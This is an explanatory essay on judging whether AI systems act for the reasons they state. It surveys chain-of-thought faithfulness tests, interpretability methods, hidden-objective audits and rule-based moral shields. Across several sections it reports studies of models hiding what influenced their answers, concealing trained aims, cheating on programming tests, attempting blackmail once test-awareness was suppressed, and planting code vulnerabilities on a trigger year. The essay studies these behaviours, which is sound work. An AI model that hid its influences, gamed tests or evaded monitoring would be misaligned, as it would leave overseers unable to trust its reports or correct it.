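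Researchers can find such unmentioned influences by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 25 per cent.

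Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They biased prompts towards certain answers, for example by arranging the correct answers to earlier questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert. These cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Reasoning models also often leave out what influenced their answers, even though they write much more. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and information that the model should not have had. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so a longer chain is not a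 sign of a more faithful one. Anthropic also tested models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned the hints in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 498 questions on academic subjects, the hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Low faithfulness is therefore not inevitable, though even the best of these models left out the hint in about one case in ten.

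Deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint takes judgment. A model might write "the user suggests C, but let me check" and then find an argument for C. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases, the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that took the form of a user's suggestion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The choice of method could therefore explain small differences between models, but not a gap of 50 points.

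A simple keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. Final answers might also mention the hint less often because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

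Leaving out an influence does not always make a system look better. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry Finn also left out his best motive when he explained himself.

An assessor could use the same method on the hospital's System B, which picks whichever patient came by ambulance. Suppose B wrote a chain of thought that covered only oxygen levels and blood pressure. If she swapped how the two patients arrived and B then picked the other one, she would know that the chain had left out something that affected the choice. If the chain did mention the ambulance, that would not prove the ambulance affected the choice, because a model may list every detail in the record.

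To test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer, researchers can alter its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut Claude models' chains short or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after researchers change a crucial step, the model probably didn't rely on that step. The answers depended on the chains much more in some tasks than in others, so a model that relies on its stated reasoning in arithmetic may not do so in ethics.

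System C, which helps the needier patient only to pass an audit, is harder to catch in this way, because its chain of thought could compare the patients accurately and never mention the audit. A mention of the audit would be better evidence of its reasons than any number of remarks about the patients' welfare. Training often rewards models for writing what people approve of, and seldom for writing that they are helping a patient only to satisfy an auditor. A chain of thought can therefore help detect bad aims even if it is a poor guide to good ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

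### Justifications that do not fit the choice

Sometimes an assessor can catch an unfaithful justification without planting anything, because it does not fit the decision it is supposed to explain. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. They classified the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through following society's rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. About half of people's moral reasoning is at stage 4 and about a fifth is at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86 per cent of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

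Across all the models, justifications and choices were broadly aligned, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly combined a justification at stage 5 or 6 with a choice that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest for two large models with special training in reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to talk like morally mature people without giving them the reasoning that such talk normally expresses. They call this *moral ventriloquism*, and acknowledge that they cannot prove it from the models' answers alone.

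Assigning choices to Kohlberg's stages is questionable because the stages describe people's reasons rather than their choices. Two people at the same stage can disagree about whether the man should steal the drug, and someone might refuse to steal it out of respect for the law or because of a universal principle about property. A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choice would be much clearer if its stated reason was that life matters more than property but its advice was to let the man's wife die.

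In that case, the principle the model stated would not have determined its choice. We learn much less when a justification does fit the choice, because a model could choose an option for any reason and then write a justification that fits.

### Defending a verdict under questioning

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) proposes judging a justification by whether it survives challenge. Like the same researchers' consistency test, this method needs no answer key. Nine models decided 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then defended both the reasoning they had written before the verdict and the justification they gave with it.

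The test relies on *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued. Each comes with critical questions that expose its usual weaknesses. Suppose a model recommends telling a patient a painful truth because she would otherwise stop trusting her doctors. This is an argument from consequences, so the questions might include how likely she is to find out and whether the truth could harm her more than losing trust in her doctors would. One language model identifies the scheme and fits its questions to the case, and the model under test answers them. Two language models then judge whether the tested model's claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant and whether together they sufficiently support the conclusion.

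The models did well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89, where 0.5 means a defence partly met the criteria. The judges found at least one failure in 18.2 per cent of the defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two thirds of these, mostly because they offered too little support for their conclusions. Weak defences generally contained a lot of hedging, but a model contradicted itself or gave up its original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cases.

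The reasoning a model gave before its verdict often followed a different scheme from the justification it gave with the verdict. This happened in 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences were the main scheme in about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the reasoning relied mainly on them. Some of the mismatch may be labelling error, because a single model identified all the schemes and had to choose one even when a text contained several arguments.

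The scores are little evidence of why a model reached its verdict. System B could defend its choice in any of the 940 pairs where the patient who came by ambulance was also the needier one. It could point to her oxygen level and answer every question truthfully, although that had nothing to do with the choice. In the other 60 pairs it would have to defend the wrong patient, and good questions should reveal the weakness of its case. So the test can detect B's wrong choices, but it can't show that B made the right ones for a bad reason. C always picks the right patient, so its best defence would be indistinguishable from A's.

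If the justification was not the cause, the test measures instead whether good reasons for the verdict exist and whether the model can produce them when someone objects. Both are worth knowing, because the family of a patient who didn't get the bed can reasonably demand a sound justification, whatever caused the verdict. An appeal court can likewise uphold a ruling on grounds that the original judge did not give. This makes the ruling acceptable, but it doesn't show why the judge made it or how she will rule next time.

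Henselmans and colleagues go further. They think their results count against an extreme version of Haas and colleagues' facsimile problem, on which a model that only reproduces patterns would fail as soon as someone challenged the steps of its argument. The results show that the models can do more than recite an opening argument. But a model can also learn from its training data to answer objections well, even if its verdicts have some other basis. Henselmans and colleagues point out that models which defend their verdicts well can still give inconsistent verdicts, as their earlier study of the pollution leak and other scenarios found. A model might reach opposite verdicts on two paraphrases of a case and defend both well.

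### People also invent reasons

People often give sincere but false accounts of why they did something, which psychologists call *confabulation*. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They said they had chosen based on quality. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

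People's explanations of their moral opinions can also be unreliable. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a questionnaire about moral issues and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of their answers. When asked to explain these answers, the participants missed most of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

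The stockings experiment works much like the tests with planted hints. In both, researchers introduce an influence, confirm that it changes choices, and find that the explanations leave it out. One might conclude that it is unfair to distrust language models for something people often do.

The shoppers who confabulated were wrong about their own reasons, but they weren't lying. Similarly, a chain of thought that omits a hint is not enough to show that a model is deceiving anyone. An assessor who wants to know what a decision depended on still needs an accurate explanation, and a sincere one can be wrong. People's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence too, so comparing models to people gives no reason to trust a model's account more.

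When a lot depends on a decision, we don't simply take people's word for their reasons. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if she sincerely believes the shares would not influence her. Researchers testing a new drug often keep the doctors who assess the patients from knowing who received it. The hospital could similarly delete the means of arrival from the records before B sees them. It would then not need to ask B whether the ambulance had made a difference, but it would have to check that no other detail in the records revealed that a patient came by ambulance.

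We also have some reasons to trust people's explanations that we lack for a model's. We share many motives with other people, so we can often tell when an explanation is implausible. People tend to feel bound by the reasons they give. A manager who has told her staff that she promoted Anna for her sales figures will find it awkward to ignore the figures next year. A model that keeps no memory between conversations is not constrained by an explanation it gave yesterday, and it may decide the next case on different grounds.

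On the other hand, a model's explanation is much easier to check. If the model says it turned down a family because of their income, the assessor can lower the income and run the case again. If the model still turns them down, income was probably not the deciding factor, or not the only one. She can also use the explanation to find features she would not have thought to test. Explanations that cite an aim are harder to check this way, and she may have to compare them with what happens inside the model.

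## What can examining the inside of a trained model show?

Anyone with a copy of a trained model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change some of them and let the computation continue. Nobody can do this with the manager who promoted Anna. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a large model computes billions of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that outsiders often cannot see these numbers because many companies let people use a model only by sending it text.

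Suppose an assessor suspects that the charity's model relies on postcodes. She could try to establish whether the postcode is present in the model's internal activity, whether it affects the decision, and how it does so. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and a method that works for one may not work for the next.

### Scoring the inputs

*Attribution*, the easiest method, hardly looks inside the model. It scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Some versions measure how much the output would change if that part changed very slightly. Others remove the part and measure how much the output changes. The result is a map of the pixels that mattered in a photograph, or a set of highlighted words in a letter.

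Different methods of measuring how much each input mattered can give different results for the same decision. Suppose a system multiplies a patient's need by 0.1, adds 0.9 if the patient came by ambulance, and caps the score at 0.9. A patient with a need of 0.8 who came by ambulance would have 0.98, so she gets 0.9. Slightly changing either input leaves her score at 0.9, so a method based on slight changes rates the importance of both inputs as 0. Removing the ambulance arrival lowers her score to 0.08, so a method based on removal rates its importance as 0.82.

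Barez and colleagues report that such disagreements are common enough to be a concern. They also report that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. These methods give the same explanation whatever the model has learned, so we can't use them to find out what it has learned.

Even an accurate score shows only that an input mattered. If the word "coats" gets a high score in the letter from the family whose children sleep in their coats, the model may have treated it as a sign of a cold home, or it may have learned that letters mentioning children's clothes usually came from families who got a grant.

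### Reading a feature from internal activity

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and each of its dozens of layers computes new lists from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that predicts some fact from them. To build one for postcodes, the assessor runs the model on 1,000 applications, saves the activations at one layer and adjusts the probe's weights until the probe can tell the districts apart. If the probe is nearly always right on new applications too, information about the district is present at that layer.

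*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probes, compares them to thermometers because they take a measurement without influencing the model. The comparison also suggests their main weakness, since a thermometer can show that a pipe is hot without showing that the heat does anything useful. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), a powerful enough probe can extract much the same information from every layer, with no guarantee that the model uses any of it.

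*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this directly using a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns, few of which are active at once. The researchers ranked these patterns by how much a probe relied on them, and again by how much the model's choice between "true" and "false" depended on them. Removing patterns that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of random ones. Removing patterns that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

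It can also be hard to tell what probes for moral content have detected. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three language models moral questions in two forms, either whether an action was acceptable given some social rule or whether it was acceptable given its effects on those involved. Probes could tell the two forms apart perfectly when the test questions followed the same templates as the training questions.

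On 32 newly worded questions, however, the probe for one of the models was right only 59 per cent of the time, while a simple search for telltale words was right 75 per cent of the time. Shi also trained the probe on all but one of the sources and tested it on the remaining one, in which both forms of the question opened with nearly the same words. Its accuracy was 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probe had apparently learned more about wording than about moral reasoning. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed, and leaves open whether they reason from rules or consequences.

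*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models arrange moral concepts internally in a way that matches human judgments, and concludes that the models do more than mimic moral language. The arrangement alone doesn't establish this, because a thesaurus also puts cruelty near harm and betrayal near disloyalty. To show that a model uses a moral concept when it judges a case, researchers have to change the concept inside the model and see whether the judgment changes.

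### Changing an internal state

Researchers can do this with an intervention, in which they run the model on a case, alter part of its activations partway through, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. A calculation with invented weights shows what this adds.

Patient P has a need of 0.8 and came by ambulance, which counts as 1. Patient Q has a need of 0.6 and did not come by ambulance, which counts as 0. One system weights need at 1 and arrival by ambulance at 0, while another weights them at 0.1 and 0.9. Each system stores all four values, multiplies them by its weights and picks the patient with the higher total.

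| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | P 0.80, Q 0.60: picks P | P 0.98, Q 0.06: picks P |
| Stored arrival values swapped | P 0.80, Q 0.60: picks P | P 0.08, Q 0.96: picks Q |
| Stored need values swapped | P 0.60, Q 0.80: picks Q | P 0.96, Q 0.08: picks P |

Both systems store the means of arrival, so a probe would find it in both. But swapping the stored values shows that only the system with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 uses them for this choice.

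In a system this simple, the assessor could get the same result by editing the patients' records. In a large model, though, one edit may change many things at once. Replacing "came by ambulance" with "walked in", for example, may also lower the model's estimate of how ill the patient is. An internal swap can in principle change only the means of arrival. The assessor can also alter internal states that no line in the record controls, such as the system's prediction of whether it will be audited.

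The table doesn't show *why* arrival counts for so much. It would look the same whether the system learned from a hospital where ambulance patients were much sicker than the others, the managers wanted to get ambulances back on the road, or a programmer typed the weights in the wrong order. To explain a fixed formula, an assessor has to look at its history. If the system plans, part of the explanation may be in some further internal state, which the assessor would also have to find.

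Interventions on real models are less tidy, because nobody has marked where the values are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way of finding some of them in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how a small change in the first list affects the second, and E averages this over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a model's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the step that normally turns its final activations into words gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

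In one experiment, a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in two larger models. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number, and that the swap did not work merely because the pattern for "spider" already contained a trace of "8".

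Another experiment shows that a model can represent a feature throughout but use it only some of the time. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" pattern was active in both tasks, but replacing it affected only the first.

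So a swap that has no effect doesn't show that the model ignored the information. The model needed information about the language to continue the passage, so it must have used that information in some other form. Similarly, if an assessor swapped one pattern for "ambulance" and saw no change, the means of arrival could still have played a part.

When changing a model's activations affects its output, the effect should be compared with that of a random change. When Shi added the pattern that separated the two forms of question to a model's activations, its judgments shifted substantially. For questions about rules in which the action was permissible, the odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" rose by a factor of about 7.6. But in a comparison at a lower strength, two random patterns also shifted the judgments, by 45 and 37 per cent as much as Shi's pattern did. Some of the effect may therefore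 come from disturbing the activations, whatever pattern is added.

The same kind of intervention can also have different results in different models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied which ethical framework models invoked at each step of their reasoning. The framework changed between more than half of consecutive steps, and fewer than one in five chains of reasoning used a single framework throughout. Altering activations while the models reasoned strengthened the relationship between consistency and accuracy in one model and eliminated it in another. An assessor who understands how one model uses an ethical framework therefore still has to examine other models separately.

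### Tracing the route to an output

Showing that a model uses a feature leaves open what happens between the feature and the output. *Circuit tracing* tries to fill this gap. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out. It has four steps:

1. Build a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but does part of its work with simpler units. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million of them. People can often interpret such a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.
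2. Run the replacement on a prompt and calculate how strongly each active unit influences the others and the output. Add *error nodes* to account for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
3. Remove the influences that make little difference and group units with related meanings. The result is a diagram of how the model may have reached its output.
4. Test the diagram by suppressing or swapping the corresponding activity in the original model.

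The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed activity for "Dallas" leading to activity for "Texas", which combined with activity for "capital" to produce the answer. Suppressing the "Dallas" activity in the original model weakened the "Texas" activity but barely affected the activity that prompts the model to name a capital. Replacing the "Texas" activity with "California" activity changed the answer to "Sacramento".

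These results are evidence of how the model used a feature, not just that it used it. They also show that the model used a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route. Similarly, the charity's model might have one route that estimates a family's need from its income and size, and another that goes straight from its postcode to approval. If both contributed to the same decision, calling either one the sole basis would be misleading. The assessor would have to find out how much each contributed, and what the model would do if the two routes supported different decisions.

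Circuit tracing can also reveal a simple kind of aim. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. Activity for "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Gurnee and colleagues later showed that such a plan can shape the words leading up to the rhyme. When they changed a planned ending from "fight" to "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

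However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Even the successful diagrams cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Looking for hidden aims

A planned rhyme is easy to recognise because it soon appears on the page, but a system that behaves well for a bad reason may never reveal its aim in this way. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a system to see whether people could find its aim. They trained a language model to believe that *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They also trained it to satisfy those biases and to hide that it was doing so.

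Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The exercise compared *black-box* access, where an investigator can only send text and read the replies, with *white-box* access, which includes the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that people can uncover an aim a model has learned to conceal. But with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could matter as much as differences in access.

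Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with their own method. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 top-ranked words even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who did not would have had to pick them out from a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

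The words are also ambiguous. The model had learned facts about biased reward models as well as the aim of pleasing them, and either could explain why "reward" was on the list. The same doubt applies to a second model in the study, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it answered ordinary programming requests, but many of them had already appeared when it had only trained on documents describing such cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating.

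*AuditBench* compares methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then had up to ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, which used another model to write many varied fragments of text for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent. No tool that examined the models' internals did as well. Such tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more robustly against confessing.

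One failure helps to explain this. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed activity related to the format of programming tests, but the investigator did not know what to make of it, asked general questions about coding, and never guessed the behaviour. Internal evidence may therefore be more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one. *AuditBench* measures only whether the investigator names the behaviour, so its results are not evidence against using internals to find out why a model behaves as it does.

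These comparisons also depend on how the researchers made the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often the more a model talked about its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Prompting may work less well on models that don't mention their bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether results for planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally in training.

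Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing for the hospital's System C, in an experiment without a planted aim. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a well-known fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the assistant down that day and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them its written reasoning identified the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

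Changing the emails could not have shown this so directly, because a model that suspects a test may treat any reassurance as part of the test. Suppose C multiplies each patient's need by 1 if it expects an audit and by 0 if it doesn't. If an assessor sets that internal value to 0, every patient scores 0 and C picks the first name on the list. The assessor would learn that C's choice depends on whether it expects an audit, without having to convince C that there will be none.

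Sonnet's result is more mixed. It still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on suspecting a test. The patterns for words such as "scenario" and "experiment" may also have other functions, in which case removing them disturbed more than the model's suspicion. But a few refusals apparently did depend on that suspicion, and the model's behaviour in the original 180 runs gave no sign of this dependence.

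### From cause to reason

Suppose the assessor finds a pattern that she labels "severity of illness". When she raises its value for one patient, the system gives that patient the bed. She has shown that the pattern causes the choice, but she needs to know more to conclude that the system chose the patient *because* the patient was severely ill.

The label given to a pattern inside the model might be wrong. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal activity that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. An intervention changes the vehicle, but the label is an interpretation of the content. If ambulance crews write "urgent" in their notes more often than anyone else, a pattern that responds to that word would be active for most severely ill patients.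 The assessor could easily label it "severity" when it is really a proxy for severity. Lindsey and colleagues describe some of their labels as very rough.

The assessor can expose a wrong label by testing cases where the rival interpretations imply different results. She could give the model a severely ill patient's notes that lack the word "urgent", and a mildly ill patient's notes that contain it. She can't rule out every alternative interpretation this way, but nobody can do so for a person's concepts either. A label that passes many such tests deserves some trust.

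Even a correct label may not show what role the content plays. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fraud" active in one model while it read search results fabricated to mislead it. The same words were active in another model when it passed off its own assistant program's approval as a human's. The words therefore appeared both when a model had apparently recognised a deception and when a model was carrying one out. As the researchers acknowledge, their method lists concepts without showing how the model combines them. "Harm" on such a list might mean that the model is trying to prevent harm, is trying to cause it or has just read about it.

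Showing that a pattern affects a choice does not show that it counted *in favour* of that choice. Davidson's climber loosened his grip because of a thought that gave him a reason to, but he did not do it for that reason. A forceful intervention can similarly push a model's activations so far from their normal range that the output changes for no relevant reason. Shi checked for this and found that about 94 per cent of the altered values stayed within three standard deviations of their usual average. Circuit tracing can provide better evidence. If it shows that severity raises a patient's total and that the system then compares the totals, severity is doing what a consideration in favour should do.

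The assessor also needs to know what aim the consideration served. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took a model that sometimes gave misleading reports about its work and trained it to write ethical reflections when somebody interrupted a task to ask for them. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active, and removing them raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference.

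This is good evidence that patterns related to honesty made the reports more honest. It doesn't show whether the model now treats honesty as important in itself or as something its training favoured. Markovits's man who ran into the burning house also acted on a good consideration, but he did so for a reward. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have to look for another state that the effect depends on, such as an expectation of approval, and remove it.

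Finally, the assessor may have missed something. Suppose she traces a route from need to the choice and finds none from an expected audit. That is weak evidence that the audit played no part if her method accounts for only some of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues can read patterns that make up at most 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, and they do not claim that every hidden strategy would show up in those patterns. Misbehaviour that is sufficiently practised might not show up there.

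An assessor may not need to understand everything a model computes to explain a single decision. If the model still makes the same choice when she blocks everything except the computation she has identified, whatever she missed probably made little difference. But this doesn't show how the model would choose in other circumstances. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. A perfect account of how such a model wrote a program in 2023 might not reveal that it would insert vulnerabilities in 2024. It is therefore easier to show that a system acted for a bad reason than to show that it never would.

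### Do only whole agents have reasons?

Some philosophers would say that the inside of a model is the wrong place to look for its reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people have always explained and justified what they do without knowing anything about the neural networks in their brains. It concludes that explaining an AI system doesn't require knowledge of its internal structure either. One could go further and argue that reasons belong only to whole agents. When Larry goes for a haircut, it is Larry who wants one, not his neurons. If the same is true of AI systems, then nothing inside a system could be its reason.

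*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats individual neurons as reasons and calculates their strengths. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, a neuron might be a reason of strength 2.36 for the proposition that the image shows a 3. These are reasons in the sense of evidence, as dark clouds are a reason to expect rain. The calculation can show what a neuron's activity supports without showing the reasons for which the network as a whole acted, so it is compatible with the view that only whole agents have motivating reasons.

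They can also accept that internal facts are *evidence* of an agent's reasons. After some strokes, people stop noticing things on their left. Suppose a patient leaves the food on the left half of his plate and says that he is full. If a scan shows the kind of damage that causes this problem, and he finishes the meal once a nurse turns the plate round, we no longer believe his explanation. The damage helps show that he didn't leave the food because he was full, even though the damage itself wasn't his reason for leaving it.

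People can usually judge each other's reasons without looking inside because they share so many motives, but an assessor can't assume a model shares them. Anyone who distinguishes between a program that weighs harm and a lookup table with the same outputs already accepts that what happens inside a system matters.

The objection is still a useful reminder that an AI system includes more than its neural network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as explaining the network in isolation from the system around it. An AI agent in use also has instructions, software tools and often notes it saved earlier. Suppose the charity's agent turns down a family because of a note reading "incomplete application", which it wrote last week after misreading a form. Tracing the network's activity today would lead the assessor to the note. To find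 out why the agent wrote it, she would have to examine the records of last week's work.

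## Can a system be built so that its reasons are open to inspection?

Researchers use probes, planted hints and altered test cases to try to recover the basis of a decision from a system that nobody designed to reveal it. Engineers can instead write down the considerations a system should act on, and build it so that these determine what it may do. The lender's points formula already works this way, but it can't steer a robot or hold a conversation. Trained models can do such things, but they are harder to build this way.

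The usual way to teach such a model moral behaviour is to reward it. Suppose a robot trained by reinforcement learning earns 10 points for pulling someone out of a river and loses 8 for knocking someone in. These numbers also determine whether it will knock one person in when that is the only way to save another, even if the designers never considered that case. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object that this method assumes we can put numbers on moral quality, and that it leaves the robot's actions without a justification anyone could state. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which shares its main title with Markovits's article, they propose keeping rewards for the robot's ordinary work and handling morality with a list of written reasons.

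### Default rules

The list uses a logic from the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A *default rule*, written X → Y, means that the fact X is a reason to do Y. Unlike a strict rule, a default rule can give way to a more important one and still count as a reason. A complete theory, ⟨W, D, <⟩, consists of the facts of the situation (W), the default rules (D), and a ranking of some or all of those rules (<), where δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ takes priority over δ₁.

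In the example Baum and colleagues use, a robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and anyone who falls into the river will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. It has two rules:

- δ₁: B → wait. If someone is on the bridge (B), that is a reason to wait.
- δ₂: D → rescue. If someone is drowning (D), that is a reason to rescue them.

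The dilemma arises when the person on the bridge is blocking the robot's way to the person in the water. W then contains B, D and the fact that the robot can't both wait and rescue.

To work out what the robot ought to do, we look for a set of rules, S, that an ideal reasoner could adopt. Given S, a rule is *binding* if it meets three conditions:

1. Its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S.
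2. The facts and those conclusions don't rule out its own conclusion.
3. No higher-priority rule whose premise holds has an incompatible conclusion.

S is a *proper scenario* if the binding rules are exactly the rules in S. With two rules, there are only four sets to check:

| Rules in S | Binding if neither rule has priority | Binding if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Rescue |
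| Wait | Wait (proper) | Neither |
| Rescue | Rescue (proper) | Rescue (proper) |
| Both | Neither | Neither |

If neither rule has priority, a robot that adopts only the waiting rule is consistent, because waiting rules out a rescue and nothing rules out waiting. The same is true of a robot that adopts only the rescue rule, so the theory allows either. If rescue has priority, it defeats the waiting rule, and the only proper scenario is to rescue.

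### Turning the rules into a filter

"Wait" and "rescue" are not movements, so Baum and colleagues identify each with the sequences of movements that would carry it out. The robot only has to choose its next step, so they collect the first steps of these sequences in a set called T₁. In the dilemma, rescuing requires the robot to move down onto the bridge, and waiting allows anything else:

T₁(wait) = {up, left, right, idle, pull out}

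T₁(rescue) = {down}

The program detects the conflict because no action is in both sets. It then selects a proper scenario, at random if there are several, and permits only actions that fulfil every obligation in it. Researchers call such a filter a *shield*. The learner still chooses among the permitted actions according to its rewards.

Suppose the robot has both rules but no ranking, and the random choice favours waiting. The shield removes "down", and the robot leaves the person in the water. A *moral judge*, which can be a human or another program, then returns the pair (rescue, D), meaning that the robot should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. If the robot had no such rule, the program would add it. Here the robot already has the rule, so the program only ranks it above the rule the robot acted on, giving δ₁ < δ₂. In the next such dilemma the robot moves down at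 once, even though this pushes the person on the bridge into the river.

Many people would think the robot has learned the wrong lesson. Baum and colleagues find the ranking intuitively convincing, but they distinguish between an action being supported by the reasons an agent *has* and being supported by the reasons there really are. The shield can guarantee only that the robot's actions are supported by the reasons it has. Still, anyone who thinks it wrong to endanger a bystander can point to δ₁ < δ₂ and ask for its reversal. If the robot had trained on rewards of 10 and −8, it would have no explicit ranking to reverse.

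### What researchers have built so far

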